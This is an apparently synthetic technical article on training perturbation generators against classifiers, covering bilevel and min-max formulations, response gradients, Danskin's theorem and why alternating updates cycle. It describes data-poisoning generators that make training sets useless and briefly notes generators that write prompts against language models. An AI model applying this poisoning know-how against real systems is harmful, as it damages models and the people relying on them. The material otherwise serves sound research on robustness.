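# Training an attack generator against a target model: bilevel formulations, alternating updates and why they often fail to converge

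## What it means to train a generator against a model

An adversarial attack is an input, or a change to an input or a training set, designed to make a machine-learning model fail. The best-known attacks add a small perturbation to an image so that a classifier puts it in the wrong class. An attacker can run an optimiser on each image to find a perturbation, or can train a second neural network, called the generator, to produce perturbations. The model that the generator is trained to defeat is called the target model. Researchers have trained generators against classifiers of images and time series, and more recently against language models, where the generator writes a prompt.

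Training a generator is ordinary deep learning when the target model's weights are fixed, but often they are not. A defender may train the target on the generator's output, or the attacker may want to poison a model that has not been trained yet. Each network's best weights then depend on the other's, and the usual method of alternating updates between the two is not generally guaranteed to converge.

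### Notation, and what a generator saves

Let $f_\theta$ be the target model with weights $\theta$, and $g_\xi$ the generator with weights $\xi$. The generator takes a clean input $x$, whose label is $y$, and outputs a perturbation $g_\xi(x)$, so the target receives $x+g_\xi(x)$. The loss $\ell$ is large when the target is wrong. No coordinate of $x$ may change by more than $\epsilon$. *Learning to Confuse* (Feng, Cai and Zhou, 2019), which uses this notation, enforces the bound by having the generator's last layer output $\epsilon\cdot\tanh(\cdot)$, which cannot exceed $\epsilon$ in magnitude for any weights.

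The standard attack without a generator is projected gradient descent (PGD). It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, takes a small step that raises the loss, clips the result back inside the bound and repeats. Ten steps require ten forward and backward passes through the target for every input, while a trained generator needs one forward pass through its own network. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2020) also write in *Learning to Defense by Learning to Attack* that searching separately for each sample involves a very large search space, whereas a single network shared across samples can learn structure common to many perturbations.

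The saving has a price, because one set of weights has to serve every input:

$$\max_\xi\;\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x+g_\xi(x)),y)\big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\Big].$$

The right-hand side is the best possible attack on each input, which PGD also only approximates, so in practice either PGD or a generator can produce the stronger attack. *GENADA* (Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues, 2026) trained generators against time-series classifiers on three datasets with three target architectures. Measured by the share of test inputs whose predicted label changed, its single-pass generator beat a ten-step iterative attack in three of the nine pairings, in one case by 0.951 to 0.893. It did much worse in others, at worst 0.456 to 0.887. These figures use the best of several generator architectures for each pairing, which somewhat favors the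 generator. Training also requires gradients through the target, or a stock of attacks computed with them, although the finished generator runs without them.

### Three problems that go by the same name

In the fixed-target problem, $\theta$ is a constant:

$$\max_\xi\;\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x+g_\xi(x)),y)\big].$$

This is a single-level optimisation problem. It is non-convex, like all neural-network training, but only $\xi$ changes during training. A failed run has the usual causes, such as a poor learning rate or a network that is too small. GENADA solves a problem of this kind.

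In the min-max problem the target trains on the attacked inputs, and both players act on one function:

$$\min_\theta\max_\xi\;L(\xi,\theta),\qquad L(\xi,\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x+g_\xi(x)),y)\big].$$

Replacing $g_\xi$ with a separate PGD search gives adversarial training, the defence that *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) put in min-max form. Jiang and colleagues replaced the search with an attack network and trained it alongside the classifier. Adversarial Example Games, another framework of this type, trains the generator against a whole class of classifiers.

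The corrupted-data problem has two objectives. The victim trains on perturbed examples, and the attacker's score is the victim's loss on clean ones:

$$\max_\xi\;\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_{\theta^*(\xi)}(x),y)\big]\quad\text{where}\quad\theta^*(\xi)=\arg\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x+g_\xi(x)),y)\big].$$

Feng and Zhou's group set up Deep Confuse, a generator that ruins a training set while leaving it looking normal, as a bilevel problem, in which the objective of an outer optimisation depends on the solution of an inner one. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Revisiting and Advancing Fast Adversarial Training Through The Lens of Bi-Level Optimization* that the min-max problem is the special case in which the attacker's loss is the defender's with the sign flipped. The Deep Confuse problem does not reduce to min-max, because the attacker and defender evaluate the same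 loss $\ell$ on different data.

Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, dispute that a shared loss is right even for adversarial training. One reason to support their view is that an attacker wants wrong labels, but the differentiable loss used to train both networks is usually cross-entropy, which a perturbation can raise without changing any label. Real attackers may also have goals that are not the exact opposite of the defender's. Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2024), in *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation*, repeat an older example of a fraudster who wants to maximise profit from stolen account details, while the email filter's goal is to sort mail correctly.

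### Who moves first

In a bilevel problem, the leader commits first and the follower responds optimally to that commitment. In $\min_\theta\max_\xi$ the model leads and the generator follows, but in the corrupted-data problem the generator leads because the victim trains after the corruption is in place. Benfield and colleagues choose the order based on when the attack happens. For example, a spammer writes emails against a filter that is already running, so the filter leads.

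The order can change the answer. For any particular pair $(\xi',\theta')$,

$$\min_\theta L(\xi',\theta)\;\le\;L(\xi',\theta')\;\le\;\max_\xi L(\xi,\theta').$$

Taking the maximum over $\xi'$ on the left and the minimum over $\theta'$ on the right gives $\max_\xi\min_\theta L\le\min_\theta\max_\xi L$, so neither player does worse by moving second. The gap can be as wide as the range of the loss. Suppose a classifier can rely on one of two features and an attacker can corrupt one of them, with loss 1 if they pick the same feature and 0 otherwise. The loss is 1 if the classifier commits first, because the attacker corrupts the feature in use, and 0 if the attacker commits first, because the classifier uses the other feature. If both sides can randomise, both orders give an expected loss of one half. The two orders also give the same value when the loss is convex in $\theta$ and concave in $\xi$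 over compact convex sets. Neural-network losses are generally neither convex in $\theta$ nor concave in $\xi$, so "the solution of the game" has no definite meaning until the order is fixed.

The bilevel problem is also ambiguous when the follower has several best responses. Benfield and colleagues distinguish an optimistic assumption, under which the follower picks the response best for the leader, from a pessimistic one, under which it picks the worst. They use the pessimistic assumption for attackers who respond to a deployed classifier. The ambiguity is hard to avoid when the follower is a large network, because many different weight settings fit the same corrupted data about equally well. The weights the victim ends up with also depend on the initialisation and batch order, so $\theta^*(\xi)$ is not strictly a function of $\xi$.

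### The response gradient

Suppose nonetheless that the follower's solution is locally unique. Write $A(\xi,\theta)$ for the attacker's objective and $B(\xi,\theta)$ for the loss on which the model trains, with the generator as leader. The generator needs the gradient of $A(\xi,\theta^*(\xi))$, and by the chain rule this has two parts:

$$\frac{d}{d\xi}A(\xi,\theta^*(\xi))=\nabla_\xi A+\Big(\frac{d\theta^*}{d\xi}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_\theta A.$$

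The first term is the direct effect of changing the attack with the model held fixed. The second, the response gradient, is the indirect effect through the model's retraining.

To find $d\theta^*/d\xi$ there is no need to differentiate through the whole training run. At the follower's optimum the training gradient is zero, $\nabla_\theta B(\xi,\theta^*(\xi))=0$, and it stays zero as $\xi$ moves, so its total derivative with respect to $\xi$ is zero too:

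$$\nabla^2_{\theta\xi}B+H\,\frac{d\theta^*}{d\xi}=0,\qquad H=\nabla^2_{\theta\theta}B.$$

Solving for $d\theta^*/d\xi$ and substituting gives

$$\text{response gradient}=-\,\nabla^2_{\xi\theta}B\;H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta A.$$

This formula follows from the implicit function theorem. *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (Liao, Dangel and Yu, 2026) states that the theorem requires $B$ to be twice continuously differentiable and its Hessian $H$ to be non-singular at the optimum. Neural networks tend to violate the second condition, so practitioners add a small multiple of the identity to $H$ before inverting it. They also rarely train the follower to its optimum, so they evaluate the formula at whatever weights they have.

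For a large network, the usual method is to solve $Hv=\nabla_\theta A$ approximately for the vector $v$, instead of forming $H^{-1}$, and then multiply $v$ by the mixed derivatives. A cruder method is to unroll, or differentiate through a few training steps. With a single step $\theta'=\theta-\alpha\nabla_\theta B(\xi,\theta)$ from fixed $\theta$, the part of $dA/d\xi$ that passes through the model is $-\alpha\,\nabla^2_{\xi\theta}B\,\nabla_\theta A(\xi,\theta')$. This is the formula above with the learning rate $\alpha$ in place of the inverse Hessian, so one-step unrolling ignores curvature. Liao and colleagues measured the resulting error in a linear regression where the exact inverse was available. Replacing $H$ by the identity gave a relative error of 0.17 with 10 parameters and 0.49 with 500, even after the best possible rescaling.

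This approximation matters a great deal in the corrupted-data problem. The attacker's score, $\mathbb{E}[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)]$, does not contain $\xi$, so the direct term is exactly zero with $\theta$ held fixed, and the response gradient is the entire gradient.

For example, suppose a victim with one parameter $\theta$ estimates the mean $\mu$ of some data by minimising $B=\tfrac12\mathbb{E}(\theta-x-\xi)^2$, where the attacker has shifted every training point by $\xi$. The victim settles at $\theta^*=\mu+\xi$. The clean loss $A=\tfrac12\mathbb{E}(\theta-x)^2$ does not depend directly on $\xi$. Since $H=1$, the mixed derivative is $-1$ and $\partial A/\partial\theta=\theta^*-\mu=\xi$, the response gradient is $\xi$, so it grows as the attacker shifts the data further. It vanishes at $\xi=0$, and the same holds well beyond this example, because a model trained on uncorrupted data is already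 at a minimum of the clean loss and a small change in its weights does not change that loss to first order. A generator that starts with no perturbation therefore has a response gradient of zero at the start of training.

### Danskin's theorem and the min-max case

In the min-max problem, the model leads instead, with objective $\phi(\theta)=\max_\xi L(\xi,\theta)$. Its gradient again has a direct part and a response part, and the response part contains the factor $\nabla_\xi L$. If the generator sits at an interior maximum of the same $L$, that factor is zero, so the defender can train the model on the worst attack as though it were fixed data.

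Danskin's theorem makes this precise, and it also covers worst-case perturbations on the boundary of the $\epsilon$-ball, where the gradient with respect to the attack may not be zero. As Madry and colleagues state it, the theorem requires that the set of possible attacks be non-empty and compact, that the loss be differentiable in $\theta$ for each attack, and that this gradient be continuous in $\theta$ and the attack jointly. Then $\phi$ has a derivative in every direction $h$, equal to the largest value of $h^\top\nabla_\theta L$ over the worst-case attacks. If the worst-case attack is unique, $\phi$ has an ordinary gradient, equal to $\nabla_\theta L$ at that attack. If several attacks tie for worst and their gradients in $\theta$ differ, $\phi$ has only directional derivatives.

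Practice violates nearly all of these conditions. ReLU networks are not differentiable everywhere, though *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives a version of the theorem for non-smooth losses. Compactness is a particular problem for generators because their weights range over an unbounded space. A tanh output layer can approach the extreme perturbations $\pm\epsilon$ but never reach them, so there may be no maximising $\xi$. *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning* (2020), which uses a network to produce a distribution over perturbations for each input, raises the same concern about its own search space. No one solves the inner problem exactly, either. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) states that the theorem therefore does not strictly apply, but notes that adversarial training works well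 empirically. However, *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* describes a case where a poor inner solution yields a zero direction and training stops.

Overlooking the uniqueness condition led to an error in the literature. Madry and colleagues stated a corollary that at any worst-case attack, stepping against $\nabla_\theta L$ lowers $\phi$, provided that gradient is not zero. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) refuted it with a counterexample. A simple counterexample has two weights and two attacks, with losses $\theta_1+\theta_2$ and $-2\theta_1+\theta_2$, which tie at the origin. The gradient of the first loss is $(1,1)$, and a step of size $\eta$ against it takes the first loss to $-2\eta$ and the second to $+\eta$, so the worst-case loss rises for every step size. Lowering $\theta_2$ alone would have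 reduced both losses. The original proof showed that $\phi$ rises along the gradient, which does not imply that it falls in the opposite direction when several attacks tie.

It is less clear how much this matters in training. Latorre and colleagues propose a corrected direction and report faster early gains on the image dataset CIFAR-10. But they acknowledge that plain PGD training does better on networks with ReLU and batch normalisation, and that current theory cannot explain why.

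There is also some evidence that the response term is worth keeping when the inner solution is rough. Zhang and colleagues added it to a fast form of adversarial training that uses one gradient step per attack. On CIFAR-10 with $\epsilon=8/255$, accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack rose from 45.5% to 48.8%, and the time per epoch rose from 23 to 61 seconds. They also changed how the attack is computed, so the term may not account for all of the improvement in accuracy.

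### Update schemes

With $A$ and $B$ as before ($A=B=L$ in the min-max problem), three schedules cover most published systems:

```
SIMULTANEOUS
repeat:
    u = grad_theta B(xi, theta)
    v = grad_xi    A(xi, theta)
    theta = theta - alpha*u;   xi = xi + beta*v

ALTERNATING
repeat:
    k times:  theta = theta - alpha * grad_theta B(xi, theta)
    m times:  xi    = xi    + beta  * grad_xi    A(xi, theta)

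NESTED (generator leads)
repeat:
    train theta on B(xi, .) until it stops improving
    xi = xi + beta * (grad_xi A + response gradient)
```

In the simultaneous scheme, each player updates against the other's old weights. In the alternating scheme, the second player updates against the first's new weights, so its update is a partial response to the first player's move. Only the nested scheme computes a full best response for one player, and it takes the most compute because every generator step requires a full training run of the model. If the model leads instead, the generator computes the best response, and Danskin's theorem justifies dropping the term in the model's gradient that tracks how this response changes with the model's weights.

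If applied literally to the corrupted-data problem, the simultaneous and alternating schemes never update the generator, because `grad_xi A` is zero. That gradient has to be replaced by one computed by unrolling some of the classifier's training. Feng and colleagues found that direct alternation did not converge in practice even with unrolling, and Deep Confuse instead holds the generator fixed while a newly initialised classifier trains.

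Another difference is that PGD starts each attack afresh against the current model, whereas a generator carries its weights over from one step to the next. If the generator has taken only a few steps since the model last changed, it is still partly fitted to the old model. Jiang and colleagues describe how the updates can then enter a limiting cycle if the approximate attack gives a model gradient that points against the gradient at the true worst case. Cycling can happen even in a game whose objective is the product of two numbers.

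### Four meanings of "converged"

When a paper reports that a run converged, this may mean that the parameters stopped moving. That is the easiest claim to check, but it is weak because a learning rate that decays to zero will freeze the weights wherever they happen to be. Vanishing gradients are better evidence, but they also occur at points that minimise the objective the generator is trying to maximise.

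Some people use "converged" to mean that the loss curves levelled off. When a single network is trained, a flat curve suggests that little is left to gain. When two networks are trained against each other, each one's loss depends on the other's current weights, so a curve can stay flat while both sets of weights keep changing. *AT-Field* (2026) reports a proof that the training samples in different batches of adversarial training can form a game in which gradient descent cycles, so the training loss may not converge at all.

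A third meaning is that the pair has reached an equilibrium, usually a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing alone. The two-feature game above has no equilibrium unless the players randomise, so training with fixed choices cannot reach one. Even when an equilibrium exists, training may not reach it. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan et al.) studies a linear classifier for which a unique equilibrium without randomisation exists and is provably robust, and proves that alternating best responses may still fail to converge. Each player makes a full best response at its turn, so too few inner steps cannot explain the failure.

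Finally, the attack may work on a freshly trained target. This is the meaning that matters for corrupted data, because the real victim will start from its own random weights and played no part in training the generator. Liao and colleagues test for it by retraining. They used several bilevel solvers to train generators whose perturbations were meant to make CIFAR-10 useless as training data. A new convolutional network reached 86.9% accuracy when trained on clean data, and between 23.0% and 75.1% when trained on the corrupted versions, depending on which solver had trained the generator. A generator can pass this test while its weights are still changing, and can fail it even after they settle if it has overfitted to the one model it was trained against. A defender who wants a robust model needs the reverse test, in which a new attack is optimised from scratch against the finished model.

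## Two small games in which alternating updates do not settle

In the smallest game where the usual update schedules fail, each player controls one number. One player chooses $x$ to minimize $f(x,y)=xy$, and the other chooses $y$ to maximize it. The only equilibrium is $(0,0)$, where neither player can change $f$ by moving alone. At any other point, at least one player can gain by moving. For example, if $x$ is not zero, the second player can raise $f$ without limit by changing $y$.

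A very simple attack problem has this form. Suppose the target model multiplies one feature by a weight $\theta$ to get its score, and the feature averages $\mu$ in the positive class and $-\mu$ in the negative class. The generator has one weight, $\xi$, and moves each class mean toward the other by $\xi$, to $\pm(\mu-\xi)$. If the loss is minus the score in favour of the correct class, its expected value is $\theta(\xi-\mu)$, which is $xy$ with $x=\theta$ and $y=\xi-\mu$. At the equilibrium, the generator has made the two class means equal, and the target gives the feature no weight.

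In *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks*, Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018) reach the same objective by simplifying a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN trains one network to produce realistic data and a second, the discriminator, to distinguish that data from real data. When both networks are linear, one common GAN objective becomes bilinear, meaning it is linear in each network's weights when the other's are fixed. The one-dimensional version of this objective is $xy$.

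### Simultaneous steps spiral outward

The gradient of $f$ is $y$ with respect to $x$, and $x$ with respect to $y$. If both players use the learning rate $\eta$ and step at once, then

$$x'=x-\eta y,\qquad y'=y+\eta x.$$

Squaring and adding, the cross terms $-2\eta xy$ and $+2\eta xy$ cancel:

$$x'^2+y'^2=(1+\eta^2)(x^2+y^2).$$

Every step multiplies the distance from the solution by $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$. The step direction $(-y,x)$ is perpendicular to the line from the solution to the current point, so a step of any size moves the point farther from the solution.

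With $\eta=0.1$, a lap around the solution takes about 63 steps and increases the distance from it by 37%. With $\eta=0.01$, a lap takes about 630 steps and increases the distance by 3%. A smaller learning rate slows the divergence, but no positive learning rate reverses it.

### Alternating steps go round in an orbit

If the second player waits for the first player's move, the updates are

$$x'=x-\eta y,\qquad y'=y+\eta x'.$$

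These can be rearranged as $x'+\eta y=x$ and $y'-\eta x'=y$, which makes it easy to follow the quantity $x^2+y^2-\eta xy$ through one round:

$$\begin{aligned}
x'^2+y'^2-\eta x'y' &= x'^2+y'(y'-\eta x') = x'^2+y'y\\
&= x'^2+y^2+\eta x'y = x'(x'+\eta y)+y^2\\
&= x'x+y^2 = x^2+y^2-\eta xy.
\end{aligned}$$

The quantity never changes, so the run stays on the curve where it started. At distance $r$ from the solution, the quantity equals $(1-\eta/2)r^2$ along the line $x=y$ and $(1+\eta/2)r^2$ along $x=-y$. If $\eta<2$, both are positive and the curve is an ellipse around the solution. With $\eta=0.1$, the largest distance on the ellipse is only 5% greater than the smallest. After 1,000 steps the run has circled the solution almost 16 times and is no closer to it than when it began.

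Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019), in *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent*, prove a version of this for every bilinear game $x^\top Ay$, allowing each player a different learning rate. They show that the orbits stay bounded when $\sqrt{\eta_1\eta_2}\le 2/\|A\|$, and that from almost every starting point the run returns arbitrarily close to where it started, infinitely often. The case of equality must be excluded, however. With $\eta=2$ in the game $xy$, the conserved quantity is $(x-y)^2$, which does not keep the run bounded. A run starting at $(1,0)$ goes to $(1,2)$, $(-3,-4)$, $(5,6)$ and grows without limit.

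Bailey and colleagues also show that a player who takes alternating gradient steps has bounded regret, whatever the opponent does. That is, the player's total payoff is at most a constant below what any fixed strategy would have earned. A player can therefore do well on average even if the strategies never settle.

### Looking ahead

The extragradient method, which *Frequency-Based Hyperparameter Selection in Games* (2026) credits to Korpelevich in 1976, takes a trial step, computes the gradient there, and then applies that gradient from the original point. In the game $xy$, the trial point is $(x-\eta y,\;y+\eta x)$, so the actual step is

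$$x'=x-\eta(y+\eta x),\qquad y'=y+\eta(x-\eta y).$$

Collecting terms gives $x'=(1-\eta^2)x-\eta y$ and $y'=(1-\eta^2)y+\eta x$. The cross terms cancel again, and

$$x'^2+y'^2=\big[(1-\eta^2)^2+\eta^2\big](x^2+y^2)=(1-\eta^2+\eta^4)(x^2+y^2).$$

The factor is below 1 for any $\eta$ between 0 and 1, and smallest at $\eta=1/\sqrt2$, where each step removes a quarter of the squared distance. The distance shrinks because the gradient at the trial point has turned from its direction at the starting point. The extragradient step is $\eta(-y,x)$, the same sideways movement as before, plus $-\eta^2(x,y)$, which points straight at the solution.

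Another way to see it is to imagine that both players could use the gradient at the point where they are about to arrive:

$$x'=x-\eta y',\qquad y'=y+\eta x'.$$

This update is a simultaneous step run backwards. It divides the squared distance by $1+\eta^2$, so it converges for every positive $\eta$. Mokhtari, Ozdaglar and Pattathil (2019) identify it as the proximal point method and analyse extragradient as an approximation to it in *A Unified Analysis of Extra-gradient and Optimistic Gradient Methods*. The approximation is close here because $1/(1+\eta^2)=1-\eta^2+\eta^4-\dots$ and the extragradient factor matches the first three terms. For a neural network, the exact method would require solving a large system of nonlinear equations at every step, so practical methods only approximate it.

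Extragradient resembles unrolling, but Gidel and colleagues warn against confusing them. An unrolled update for $x$ differentiates $x(y+\eta x)$, the objective after the opponent's next step, which gives $y+2\eta x$. Extragradient evaluates the ordinary gradient at the opponent's predicted position, which gives $y+\eta x$. It does not differentiate through the opponent's step, so it needs no second derivatives.

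### Optimistic steps

Extragradient computes two gradients for every update and throws the first away. The optimistic gradient method, which *Frequency-Based Hyperparameter Selection in Games* traces to Popov in 1980, computes only one. It assumes that the gradient will change by as much in the next step as it did in the last one. If $g_t$ is the current gradient and $g_{t-1}$ the previous one, the method steps along $g_t+(g_t-g_{t-1})=2g_t-g_{t-1}$. In the game $xy$ this gives

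$$x_{t+1}=x_t-2\eta y_t+\eta y_{t-1},\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t+2\eta x_t-\eta x_{t-1}.$$

For $\eta$ below one half, each step eventually multiplies the squared distance by $\tfrac12\big(1+\sqrt{1-4\eta^2}\big)$, or about $1-\eta^2$ for small $\eta$. The following results use $\eta=0.1$, a starting distance of 1 and, for the optimistic method, a previous point equal to the starting point.

| Update | Distance after 1,000 steps | Gradients per player per step |
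|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 145 | 1 |
| Alternating | between 0.95 and 1.05 | 1 |
| Extragradient | 0.0069 | 2 |
| Optimistic | 0.0063 | 1 |

If each player were limited to 1,000 gradients instead of 1,000 steps, extragradient would only get to 0.083, so the optimistic method needs less computation in this game.

These results hold beyond one dimension. *Training GANs with Optimism* (2017) proved that in bilinear games the last point of an optimistic run lies near the set of equilibria, at a distance that shrinks as the learning rate does. *Interaction Matters* (2018) proved a stronger result, that the run converges exponentially to the equilibrium, for games where the matrix is square and has full rank. Mokhtari and colleagues obtained the same kind of rate for both optimistic and extragradient steps.

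Ordinary momentum does not have this effect. It adds a multiple of the last change in the weights, whereas the optimistic method adds the last change in the gradient. *Negative Momentum for Improved Game Dynamics* (2018) includes a proof that simultaneous updates on a bilinear game diverge when both players use the same momentum coefficient.

### Averaging the iterates

An orbit around the solution has its centre close to the solution, so one could keep the alternating updates and report the average of the points visited. The updates themselves show how well this works. Each alternating step adds $\eta x'$ to $y$, so after $t$ steps the total change in $y$ is $\eta$ times the sum of all the values of $x$. Hence

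$$\bar x=\frac{y_t-y_0}{\eta t},\qquad \bar y=\frac{x_0-x_t}{\eta t}.$$

The numerators stay bounded because the run stays on its ellipse, so the average's distance from the solution shrinks in proportion to $1/(\eta t)$. With $\eta=0.1$, after 1,000 steps that distance is at most about 2% of the starting distance. Averaging converges more slowly than extragradient, whose error falls exponentially, but it requires no change to the updates.

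The same formulas hold for simultaneous steps, but their numerators grow exponentially. After 1,000 steps the point is 145 times as far away as at the start, and dividing by $\eta t=100$ leaves the average about 1.45 times as far away. The main point of Gidel and colleagues' analysis of averaging is that it helps only when the iterates stay bounded.

### Changing the learning rates

*Negative Stepsizes Make Gradient-Descent-Ascent Converge* (Shugart and Altschuler, 2025) gives a short argument that plain gradient steps cannot converge from every starting point in this game if the learning rates are never negative. With learning rates $\alpha$ for $x$ and $\beta$ for $y$, one simultaneous step multiplies $(x,y)$ by a matrix with determinant $1+\alpha\beta$, which is the factor by which the step scales areas. A method that took every starting point to the solution would have to shrink areas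 to nothing, but this factor is at least 1 when neither rate is negative, so no step shrinks an area. The argument also covers alternating updates, in which one of the two rates is zero at each half-step, and rates that decay over time.

The surprising part of their paper is that negative learning rates do work. Let $x$ take a normal step of size $h$ while $y$ steps the wrong way by the same amount, and then swap the roles:

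$$\begin{aligned}
x_1&=x-hy, & y_1&=y-hx,\\
x_2&=x_1+hy_1=(1-h^2)x, & y_2&=y_1+hx_1=(1-h^2)y.
\end{aligned}$$

The forward and backward steps cancel except for a small remainder that points toward the solution. Shugart and Altschuler prove that plain gradient steps converge in this game only if the learning rates vary over time, differ between the players and are sometimes negative. This schedule fails when the gradients are nonlinear, and they use a randomised variant for general convex-concave problems.

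### A linear classifier and a bounded attacker

In the second game, each player plays an exact best response every turn instead of taking a small gradient step. The game also limits the attacker, as real attack problems do.

Inputs have two features. The two classes are equally common, and each is Gaussian with identity covariance. Their means are $(2,0.3)$ for the positive class and $(-2,-0.3)$ for the negative class. The classifier predicts the sign of $w\cdot x$, where $x$ is now an input. The attacker may change each feature by at most $\epsilon=0.5$.

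The best attack on a linear classifier lowers the scores of positive examples and raises those of negative examples as far as possible. It moves each feature by the full 0.5, against the sign of its weight for positive examples and with the sign for negative ones. The positive mean therefore moves to $(2,0.3)-0.5\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$ and the negative mean to $-(2,0.3)+0.5\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$. Every input in a class gets the same shift, so even a tiny generator that sees the label could produce this attack exactly. The weights with the lowest error on two such Gaussian classes point along the positive mean, so the classifier's best response is to set $w$ equal to that mean after the attack.

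The first feature causes no trouble. Its mean is 2, the attacker can only bring it down to 1.5, and its weight stays positive. But the second feature has a mean of only 0.3, which the attacker can push past zero. Starting from a classifier trained on clean data, the run goes as follows:

1. The weights are $(2,0.3)$. Both are positive, so the attacker lowers both means by 0.5, to $(1.5,-0.2)$.
2. The classifier trains on this and adopts $(1.5,-0.2)$. Its second weight is now negative, so the attacker raises the second mean by 0.5, to 0.8.
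3. The classifier adopts $(1.5,0.8)$. The second weight is positive again, the attacker moves the second mean back to $-0.2$, and the run returns to step 2.

The weights then alternate between $(1.5,-0.2)$ and $(1.5,0.8)$ for ever. The error of a classifier $w$ under the worst attack is

$$\Phi\!\left(-\,\frac{w\cdot\mu-\epsilon\|w\|_1}{\|w\|_2}\right),$$

where $\mu=(2,0.3)$, $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function and $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. For $(1.5,-0.2)$ this gives $\Phi(-2.09/1.513)$, or 8.4%, and for $(1.5,0.8)$ it gives $\Phi(-2.09/1.7)$, or 10.9%.

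| Weights | Error on the data used for training | Error after the attacker responds |
|---|---|---|
| $(2,0.3)$, trained on clean data | 2.2% | 7.3% |
| $(1.5,-0.2)$, in the cycle | 6.5% | 8.4% |
| $(1.5,0.8)$, in the cycle | 4.5% | 10.9% |
| $(1.5,0)$, equilibrium | 6.7% | 6.7% |

Both classifiers in the cycle are less robust than the one trained without attacks. Both also have a lower error on their own training data than the equilibrium classifier, so someone who measured errors only against the current attack would prefer them to the better solution.

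At the equilibrium, the attacker lowers the second mean by 0.3 instead of the full 0.5. The feature then carries no information, so the classifier's best response is to give it zero weight. With that weight at zero, the attacker cannot gain from any other shift. An attacker who committed first and anticipated the retraining would also choose 0.3, because that shift leaves the two classes as close together as the bound allows.

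However, alternating best responses may leave this point even if they start there. When the weight is zero, every shift of the second feature is equally good for the attacker, but only one keeps the classifier in place. For example, if the attacker leaves the feature alone, its mean returns to 0.3, the classifier moves to $(1.5,0.3)$, and the cycle begins again.

### The general theorem

Balcan and colleagues prove that the sign flips do not require Gaussian data. Their classifier is a linear support vector machine, which minimises the hinge loss $\max(0,1-\text{margin})$ plus a penalty on the squared weights. Features must be independent given the label and have means of opposite sign in the two classes, but can otherwise follow any distribution. They call a feature non-robust if its mean has absolute value at most $\epsilon$, so that the attacker can shift the mean to or past zero. Their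 first theorem is that if a non-robust feature has a positive weight after one round of exact best responses, its weight after the next round is zero or negative, and if the weight is negative, it is zero or positive after the next round.

It follows that the squared change in the weights between rounds is at least the sum of the squared weights on features whose means are strictly below $\epsilon$. The run can therefore converge only if those weights shrink to zero. The non-convergence theorem gives conditions under which they do not. The data have one robust feature, which equals the label with some fixed probability and its opposite otherwise, and many non-robust features with bounded variance, each with a positive mean less than half of $\epsilon$. If there are enough non-robust features and the penalty on the weights is large enough, the classifier keeps a substantial share of its weight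 on them at every round. These conditions are sufficient for non-convergence but not necessary, since the two-feature game cycles even though its feature mean of 0.3 is more than half of $\epsilon = 0.5$.

They also prove that the equilibrium classifier gives zero weight to every non-robust feature, as it does in the two-feature game.

### The remedy for linear models

The remedy that Balcan and colleagues prove is to stop alternating. For a linear model, the worst attack has a formula, so one can substitute it into the loss and minimise over the weights alone:

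$$\min_w\;\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,1-y\,w\cdot x+\epsilon\|w\|_1)\big]+\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|_2^2,$$

where $y$ is now the label, $\pm1$. They call this optimal adversarial training and prove that its solution gives no weight to non-robust features. The term $\epsilon\|w\|_1$ makes every weight costly in proportion to the damage that an attacker could do through it. A feature whose mean is smaller than $\epsilon$ costs more than it contributes.

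Bose, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Example Games*, derive the same kind of objective for logistic regression. They show that the solution and the full-strength attack on that solution form an equilibrium if none of the solution's weights is exactly zero. In the two-feature game, the second weight is zero, and the full-strength attack is not the equilibrium attack.

Balcan and colleagues compared the two procedures on synthetic data with 2,000 weak non-robust features and one robust feature that predicted the label correctly 70% of the time. Alternating training gave 100% accuracy on clean data and 0% under attack, while the substituted objective gave 70% on both. They also trained linear classifiers to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s, allowing the attack to change each pixel by up to 64/255. After ten rounds, accuracy under attack was around 80% with the substituted objective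 and 20% with alternating training.

Each round in these experiments took five gradient steps on the classifier. With only one step per round, the two procedures performed about equally well. With a second step, the accuracy under attack of the alternately trained classifier fell by 10 points, and with a third by almost 20. The paper describes this as surprising, but Danskin's theorem explains why the methods agree at one step. As long as no weight is zero, a single step against a fresh worst-case attack is also a step on the substituted objective. The second step differs because it trains against an attack that is already out of date.

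The two-feature game behaves in the same way. Suppose the classifier moves only a tenth of the way to its best response before the attacker moves again. If the second weight is positive, the update can take it no lower than $-0.02$, and if it is negative, no higher than $0.08$. The weight soon stays between those limits instead of jumping between $-0.2$ and $0.8$. Once the first weight has settled at 1.5, the worst-case error stays below 6.9%, close to the equilibrium value of 6.7%. The weight still cycles, but too little to do harm. With simultaneous updates in the game $xy$, by contrast, the distance from the solution grew at every learning rate, however small.

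### What carries over to neural networks

The algebra of the first game is exact only for bilinear objectives, where neither player's loss has curvature in that player's own weights. Curvature can damp the rotation or make it worse, and results for non-convex problems need separate assumptions. Cycling can still occur without noisy gradients or undersized networks, as it does in the game $xy$.

GAN training gives some evidence on whether the remedies also carry over. Gidel and colleagues trained GANs on CIFAR-10 with variants of the Adam optimiser and measured the inception score, which rises with the quality and variety of the generated images. "Alternating" here means five discriminator updates for each generator update, and "averaged" means a uniform average of the generator's weights over training.

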